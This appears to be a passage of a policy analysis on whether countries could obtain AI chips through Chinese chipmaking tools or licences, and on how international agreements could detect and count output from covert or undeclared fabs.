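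Chinese toolmakers have also relied on imported parts, including vacuum pumps, precision valves, radio-frequency power supplies and the ceramic plates that hold the wafer. Many of these come from the United States, Japan and Europe. In December 2024 the United States blacklisted Naura and SiCarrier, as it had SMEE in 2022, and tightened controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers. Chinese companies have been replacing these parts quickly, but a buyer would need to know which ones were still foreign before treating a Chinese tool as safe from the coalition's export controls.

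### Whole fabs with a Chinese process

Element's planned fab in Tatarstan is the Russian project that most resembles a Chinese-licensed plant. Element has not named its Chinese "technology donors", which could provide anything from a full process licence to help installing machines.

Elsewhere, Chinese companies have bought existing factories. SMIC acquired a majority of LFoundry, an Italian chipmaker, in 2016 and sold its stake to another Chinese company in 2019. The packaging company Tongfu bought most of AMD's plant in Penang, Malaysia, and the Chinese fund that owns 40% of SilTerra also bought into a working business. These deals gave the Chinese owners customers and skilled staff without requiring anyone to move a Chinese process to a new site, which is the difficult part of what Russia would need. There may be smaller or less public projects.

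A licensed process would also have to match the buyer's tools. SMIC developed its 28 nm process on ASML's immersion machines and American etching equipment. If SMIC licensed it to Element, the Russian company would get detailed instructions for machines it cannot buy. SMIC would first have to adapt the process to Chinese tools, which it has good reasons to do at home anyway. Until then, a Chinese licence would be most useful in a country that can still buy from ASML, but companies there could also go to a Taiwanese company, as Tata did.

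### Why Beijing might refuse or agree

Beijing's most immediate reason to refuse exports is domestic shortage, but it also has secrets to protect, especially about tools. A foreign fab's engineers would learn how the machines work and where they fail, and some might later talk to American officials or work for a competitor. Huawei would reveal less by selling accelerators, because foreign analysts already take its chips apart.

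The threat of sanctions affects some Chinese companies more than others. Washington has already blacklisted Huawei, so it can't easily punish the company for selling to Russia. But SMIC still needs Dutch and Japanese companies to service its machines. A 28 nm licence for Element might bring SMIC a few hundred million dollars, far too little to justify risking that service. A small Chinese toolmaker with no foreign customers would have less to lose and might be Russia's most realistic supplier.

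On the other hand, exports would bring in money and spread the cost of development over more units. They would also spread Chinese standards. Huawei's chips use the company's own software and Lingqu links between processors, so an engineer who has spent two years adapting models to them will be reluctant to switch to Nvidia. If ministries in Egypt or Malaysia built their services on Ascend chips, Huawei would have an advantage when they bought the next generation. Exporting a few thousand accelerators would also give Beijing political influence while barely reducing China's own supply.

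These motives suggest that China would sell modest numbers of accelerators and rent out plenty of computing power, but keep its best chipmaking tools at home, much as Taiwan does with TSMC's newest processes.

### Is diffusion through China likelier than independent invention?

A third state could get an advanced chip supply by inventing its own tools and processes, as Russia's EUV researchers hope to do, or by waiting for Chinese technology to spread. The argument that Chinese technology will get there first depends on five premises:

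1. China will have a complete set of tools before any other state outside the coalition does.
2. Buying a working process is easier than inventing one.
3. China will at some point have tools or chips to spare.
4. Beijing will let its companies sell them.
5. Buyers will accept Beijing's terms and the American reaction.

China is clearly ahead of Russia and the other states outside the coalition. Lithography could still hold China back for many years, but it could hold the others back too, and they have fewer engineers and less money.

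Rapidus licensed IBM's process and still struggled with its memory cells, which counts against the claim that buying is easier. But IBM had never run that process in volume production, whereas PSMC has run its 28 nm process for years and can send Tata people who know what goes wrong. A Chinese licence for a mature process would be more like Tata's.

Chinese AI accelerators will probably remain scarce for as long as China's AI companies keep growing. Chinese tools for making mature chips could become available sooner. China has built so many mature fabs that it already sells their chips abroad cheaply, and once those fabs stop expanding, Chinese toolmakers such as Naura will need other customers.

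The weakest premise seems to be that Beijing would agree to supply other countries. It can get much of the revenue and influence it wants by renting out computing, which teaches the customer nothing about manufacturing. Buyers' willingness would vary by country. Egypt and Malaysia have a lot to lose by annoying Washington, while Russia, Belarus and Iran would accept almost any Chinese offer.

If, for illustration, the first two premises are certain and each of the last three independently has an even chance of holding by the mid-2030s, the chance that all five hold is one in eight. That is low, but for a 28 nm fab it is probably still well above the chance that Russia or any other single state invents a few hundred tools and the materials they need in the same period. The argument is therefore fairly convincing that Chinese equipment is the likelier route to such a fab, but it gives little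 reason to expect one soon. It is much weaker for the leading edge, where China is short of tools itself and has most to lose by sharing them.

### What spare Chinese lithography machines would change

Immersion machines would make the biggest difference, and a buyer wouldn't need many. Suppose a Chinese machine exposes 100 wafers an hour, works 70% of the time and prints ten immersion layers on each 28 nm wafer. In a month of 730 hours it could complete

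100 × 730 × 0.7 / 10 ≈ 5,100 wafers.

Ten machines could print the finest layers for a fab making about 50,000 wafers a month, the full planned capacity of Dholera. Simpler machines would print the other layers.

The same calculation shows why China might keep the machines. If the ten machines were accurate enough for the 34 patterning steps of a 7 nm process without EUV, they could support about 15,000 wafers a month in China, not far below the low estimate of the country's entire capacity at 7 nm and finer. China would probably export immersion machines only if it had more than its own advanced fabs could use, or if the machines were good enough for 28 nm but not for repeated patterning at 7 nm. A first generation could quite plausibly have that limitation, because repeated patterning requires much better alignment.

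If that happened, the coalition would lose much of its control over mature chips. Element could plan a 28 nm fab without smuggled parts, and India or Vietnam could threaten to buy Chinese machines if the Netherlands delayed a licence. American pressure on ASML to stop servicing old tools would also have less effect on customers who had another supplier.

### Dependence on Beijing

A country that bought its equipment and chips from China would escape the coalition's control only by giving Beijing similar control. Chinese engineers would service the tools, Chinese factories would make the spare parts, and Huawei would decide when to update its software. Of the five conditions, this supply could largely meet the one on legal freedom from the coalition, but it would fail the one on secure inputs as long as Beijing could stop shipments.

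Beijing has shown that it will use its power as a supplier. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. Carmakers in several countries soon faced shortages, and Beijing allowed some shipments again within weeks. It has kept adding export controls, most recently on certain robots and related technology, TechNode reported.

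Russia would have the least protection against Chinese pressure because it has no other supplier of modern accelerators. Moscow could hardly resist if Beijing raised prices or attached political conditions. The dependence might still be tolerable, since the two governments share many interests and Russia can offer energy and military technology in return. But buying from China would not give Russia chips that no foreign government can withhold.

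Countries that can buy from both the United States and China are in a better bargaining position. Egypt received an American counter-offer within days of news of a Huawei bid equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Malaysia could similarly use its interest in the 910C to press for faster American licences. This works only while Washington and Beijing are both willing to sell, and a country that relied on it would still need to own enough accelerators to get through a period when neither would sell.

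## Whether a new supply could go unmonitored

A country could escape the coalition's control, and even Beijing's, and still have outsiders counting its chips. "Unmonitored" can mean any of three things:

- Outside the coalition's law: no member government can make the fab's owner report its output or turn a customer away.
- Outside an agreement: no treaty obliges the state to declare the fab or admit inspectors.
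- Secret: nobody abroad knows that the chips exist.

A fab can be outside the coalition's law, hidden from the public, or free of treaty inspection without being all three. Russia's Mikron is outside the coalition's law in practice, yet journalists know roughly what it makes. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are subject to that law, but no treaty inspectors count chips there or at any other fab in the world, because governments have not agreed on any international limit on AI computing.

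### Three imagined cases

| Case | Outside the coalition's law? | Outside an agreement? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed Indian fab making undeclared accelerators | Largely, for chips below American thresholds | Yes, unless India signs one | The product might be, the fab is not |
| Russian 28 nm line | Yes, in practice | Yes, unless Russia signs one | The output might be, the site probably not |
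| Gulf fab whose host expels the operator | Only because the host ignores it | Yes, unless the host has signed one | No |

Suppose Tata's Dholera fab reached 28 nm and the Indian government quietly ordered chips like Google's first TPU. American law would barely restrict such chips, though Tata's contract with PSMC might. If India had signed an agreement covering such chips, it would be in breach. Secrecy would depend on people inside the fab. A technician who services a scanner may not know what a product is for, but process engineers from PSMC would notice a new design with unusually large dies.

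A Russian line, such as the one Element wants to build in Tatarstan, would have no Western staff to observe it. Element has already announced its plans, so outsiders would know where the line was but not how much it produced. Its Chinese suppliers would know more than any other foreigners, and Beijing could decide whether to share that information.

The Gulf case would be the least secret, although it sounds the most alarming. If Abu Dhabi expelled TSMC from a fab there, TSMC would still know every machine in the building and roughly how many blank wafers and how much photoresist were in stock. Those stocks would limit how much more the fab could produce, and outsiders could calculate that limit, but they would not know which chip designs it was making.

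### What gives a fab away

The table compares a fab of Dholera's planned size with a small line. The estimates use rough assumptions for a 28 nm process: 1 kWh of electricity per square centimetre of wafer, 8 cubic metres of water per wafer, and 3 millilitres of photoresist on each of 40 layers. A small line would probably use more per wafer because its air handling runs constantly, regardless of output.

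| | 50,000 wafers a month | 2,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 48 MW | 2 MW |
| Water per day | 13,000 m³ | 530 m³ |
| Immersion lithography machines | about 10 | 1 |
| Blank wafers per year | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| Photoresist per month | 6,000 litres | 240 litres |

Construction is the easiest sign of a new chip supply to see. Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network* reports a claim by the American Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was developing three more. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that used satellite images and visits to the area to trace three sites in Shenzhen, under construction since 2022. According to Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, rumours had started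 by 2023.

It was harder to establish who owned a plant than whether one was being built. The Financial Times attributed one plant to Huawei, but sources told DigiTimes that it probably belonged to another company, SWX. A plant may also change owners or products without any new construction. Public lists of fabs have gaps too. When the OECD combined commercial databases to map the world's chip production, it found that none was fully complete or accurate.

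Power and water use are good evidence of a large fab but not of a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The limit for fabs may differ, but a 48 MW fab uses far more than 10 MW and a 2 MW line far less. Electricity records are also ambiguous because fabs, smelters and paper mills all draw power steadily around the clock, so a steady 2 MW load probably comes from an ordinary factory.

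Chipmaking tools are better evidence of a new supply. A 28 nm line needs at least one immersion lithography machine. ASML knows where it installed each of its machines, and its engineers keep visiting to service them. This evidence is strong in India and the Gulf but weaker in Russia, where ASML does no servicing. Even there, The Insider was able to use customs records to see what Russian importers had bought. If Chinese companies start exporting immersion machines, Western governments will lose some of this information.

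A fab has to keep buying materials for as long as it runs, especially photoresist, which it can't stockpile for long. The number of blank wafers it buys also limits how many chips it can make. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Fabs use the same wafers and photoresist to make chips for cars and washing machines.

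Hiring may be the hardest sign of a covert chip supply to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest checking that they are not working on covert projects. At the leading edge, this group is small enough to monitor. Far more people know how to make 28 nm chips, but even a small production line would need a few hundred staff, any of whom might disclose the project.

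Teardowns work only once a product leaves the country or an outsider obtains it. Analysts can open a phone or a crashed drone and identify the chip's manufacturing process from its circuits. They cannot do this with an accelerator that stays inside a government data centre.

### Counting what a fab makes

Finding a fab does not reveal how much AI computing it produces. A year's output in H100-equivalents is

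12 × W × s × N × Y × e

where W is wafer starts per month, s is the share of wafers carrying accelerators, N is the number of dies per wafer, Y is the yield and e is the number of H100-equivalents per working chip. Fab statistics usually give only W. The OECD notes that this measure is independent of the type of chip, the yield and the size of the die.

The earlier estimates for a 28 nm fab starting 50,000 wafers a month ranged from 200,000 to 4.4 million H100-equivalents a year in raw operations, depending only on s and Y. An inspector who knew the exact wafer count could still be wrong about the fab's annual computing output by a factor of 22.

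Masks help in estimating N and e because they show the size of each die and, to an expert with enough access, what the circuits do. But one set of masks can print thousands of wafers, so a mask order is weak evidence of production volume. An Indian fab would probably order its masks from an outside company, which would see the design, but Russia plans to make its own masks in Zelenograd.

Finished chips are best counted at packaging, because a plant normally packages only dies that have passed a test. HBM orders are a second check on modern accelerators, especially Huawei's, whose output depends mainly on memory supply. This check doesn't work for chips that use ordinary DRAM, like the first TPU. If a tenth of the 50,000-wafer fab's output went to such chips at a 70% yield, they would need as much memory each year as 3.7 million 16 GB laptops. Customs officers might notice that much memory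 in a small country's imports, but they couldn't tell from the memory that it was for AI.

Chips differ in computing power, so a chip count alone doesn't measure it. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 20,656 of Google's TPU v4i chips for late 2022, which together have the computing power of only 1,440 H100s.

Serial numbers offer another way to estimate output. If a maker numbers its chips in order and analysts obtain k of them at random, the highest number being m, a good estimate of the total is

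m × (1 + 1/k) − 1.

If five chips were recovered from crashed drones and their highest serial number was 40,000, an analyst would estimate that the maker had produced about 48,000. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way in the Second World War. The method works poorly if the serial numbers don't run in order or the sample is unrepresentative.

Many chips already carry a suitable identifier. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that fabs typically burn one into each die during testing, encoding its production lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, which would reveal any later tampering without disclosing them. A fingerprint would not reveal chips that a new fab had left out of its records from the start.

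The computers that use old chips may be easier to find than the fab that made them. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. At the rated power of Google's servers, 10 MW would run about 46,000 first-generation TPUs, equal to some 2,200 H100s in raw operations. A cluster of old chips would therefore reach 10 MW, the size that satellites reliably detect, with about a fifth as much computing power as a cluster of H100s. This doesn't apply to chips in drones and cameras, which aren't housed together in one building.

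### What published proposals would do about fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing agreements on AI. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and two include limits on how many chips fabs can make. The proposals focus more on activity in monitored data centres than on new or hidden chips.

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's technical body would monitor the production of logic dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each new chip to a declared data centre.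 Any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but every transfer of chipmaking tools would need unanimous approval from the coalition's executive council. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last a few years, while a state that left the agreement could keep getting chips from a fab for many years. Sales of chips or tools to non-members would be refused by default. India would therefore have a strong reason to join, since Dholera could otherwise lose its toolmakers. Russia has already lost most of its official suppliers, so the same threat would matter mainly if China enforced it too.

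Inspection needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of production sites, records of every transfer, inventory audits, cameras and interviews with staff. They think fab inspections could begin within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds watching for new construction and using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has closed. Electricity data would suit that task well because a fall from 48 MW to almost nothing is easy to detect.

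The number of chips is a bigger difficulty. Companies once had employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive, open to abuse and unwieldy for millions of chips. Inspectors may also need to check that each chip contains the security features an agreement requires. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects the process well enough and recommends combining several.

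None of these checks finds a fab that a state has not declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat undeclared computing as a separate problem and propose finding it partly through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Similarly, nuclear inspectors measure material at declared sites but depend partly on tips from intelligence agencies to find secret ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities.

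### How many sites the proposals expect

Koopmanschap and Barten assume only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and HBM producers matter. Scher and colleagues think two or three plants probably support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, although they acknowledge China's emerging supply chain. These assumptions are reasonable for the best accelerators but would fail if an agreement also had to cover 28 nm chips. Well over a hundred fabs worldwide process 300 mm wafers, and many could make a chip like the first TPU.

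The MIRI draft would be particularly hard to enforce for old chip designs. It leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current ones partly by their large HBM capacity, which the first TPU lacked. The draft would ban any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In raw operations, 16 H100s equal about 340 first-generation TPUs, or the good dies from three wafers at a 70% yield. Inspectors could not realistically detect three missing wafers at a fab that starts 50,000 a month. But the draft is mainly meant to control the training of modern models, which the first TPU can't do, so inspectors could reasonably give such chips less attention.

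### How long a small hidden line would take

Suppose a state secretly ran the 2,000-wafer line from the earlier table, with 28 nm chips like the first TPU on every wafer and a 40% yield. It would make

2,000 × 12 × 177 × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 million chips a year,

equal to about 79,000 H100s in raw operations or 17,000 in memory bandwidth. A version with 16-bit floating-point units, which training would need, would provide at most about 26,000 H100-equivalents a year. A 90 nm line with the same yield and number of wafers, but using the 200 mm wafers common in Russia, would provide only about 1,500 in raw operations.

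| Stock, in H100-equivalents | 28 nm, raw operations | 28 nm, memory bandwidth | 28 nm, 16-bit training | 90 nm, raw operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 weeks | 7 months | 5 months | 7 years |
| 100,000 | 15 months | 6 years | 4 years | 65 years |
| 1 million | 13 years | 58 years | 39 years | over 600 years |

These times start when the line reaches full production. Building it and raising its yield would probably add four to six years. The times also don't account for breakdowns or failed chips, and they assume that the state can get memory and servers for millions of chips. A designer who used faster memory could bring the bandwidth column close to the raw-operations column.

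Using the chips would be harder to hide than making them. One year's output, installed in Google's servers, would have a rated power of about 370 MW, nearly 200 times the power the production line uses. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre that inspectors were looking for. That is true of very small clusters, but servers using these old chips would draw more power than the production line once the stock passed about 400 H100-equivalents.

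A hidden leading-edge line would matter far more. With 63 H100-sized dies per wafer and a 30% yield, a line making 2,000 wafers a month would produce more than 450,000 H100s a year. But it would normally need EUV machines from ASML and a large supply of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible now and for some years to come, and Scher and Thiergart say that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult".

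### Whether small supplies matter

Some people think production will stay easy to check because there are few advanced fabs. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. In his essay on the plan, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander calls control over new chips "easy" because the few factories that matter are in the two countries or in states they can influence. He also cites the project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

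Large numbers of weak chips are also a poor substitute for a few strong ones. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used proper AI chips. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A state with millions of old accelerators in one place would have an easier task, but it would still face the networking problems described earlier.

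The opposing case is that stockpiles of existing chips are a far more urgent problem than hidden production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's own estimate that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing if it prepared for a year before an agreement. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. The hidden 28 nm line would need 19 years to match that in raw operations.

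Better algorithms could make a small line more important. Suppose a project that would need T H100-equivalents today needs g times fewer with each passing year, while a hidden line adds n a year. The line's stock becomes large enough after t years, when

n × t = T / gᵗ.

A new supply of 26,000 H100-equivalents a year would take 19 years to reach 500,000, if the number needed for a given capability never fell. It would take under six years if that number fell by a fifth each year, and under three if it halved each year. The producer would then have only the capability that 500,000 H100s provide today, and other developers would have moved ahead unless an agreement held them back. But reaching that capability late would still matter under an agreement that aims to keep everyone below a fixed level.

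The main dispute is over how fast the computing needed for dangerous capabilities would fall. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find an algorithm that makes AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, in which case controls on large data centres would not be enough. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so limiting chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. If the reply is right, fab monitoring could stay useful for a long time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as computing needs fall, but think inspectors will lose the ability to find small data centres before that happens.

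A secret fab is also more likely to be discovered the longer the project lasts. If outsiders had a one-in-five chance of discovering it each year, it would have only a 17% chance of staying hidden through five years of construction and three of production. The one-in-five rate is a guess, and it would be lower in a closed state like North Korea, which is also much less able to build a fab. A hidden stockpile, by contrast, is largest when an agreement begins and shrinks as chips fail. Inspectors would therefore need to look for stockpiles first, but watch for new fabs for as long as the agreement lasted.
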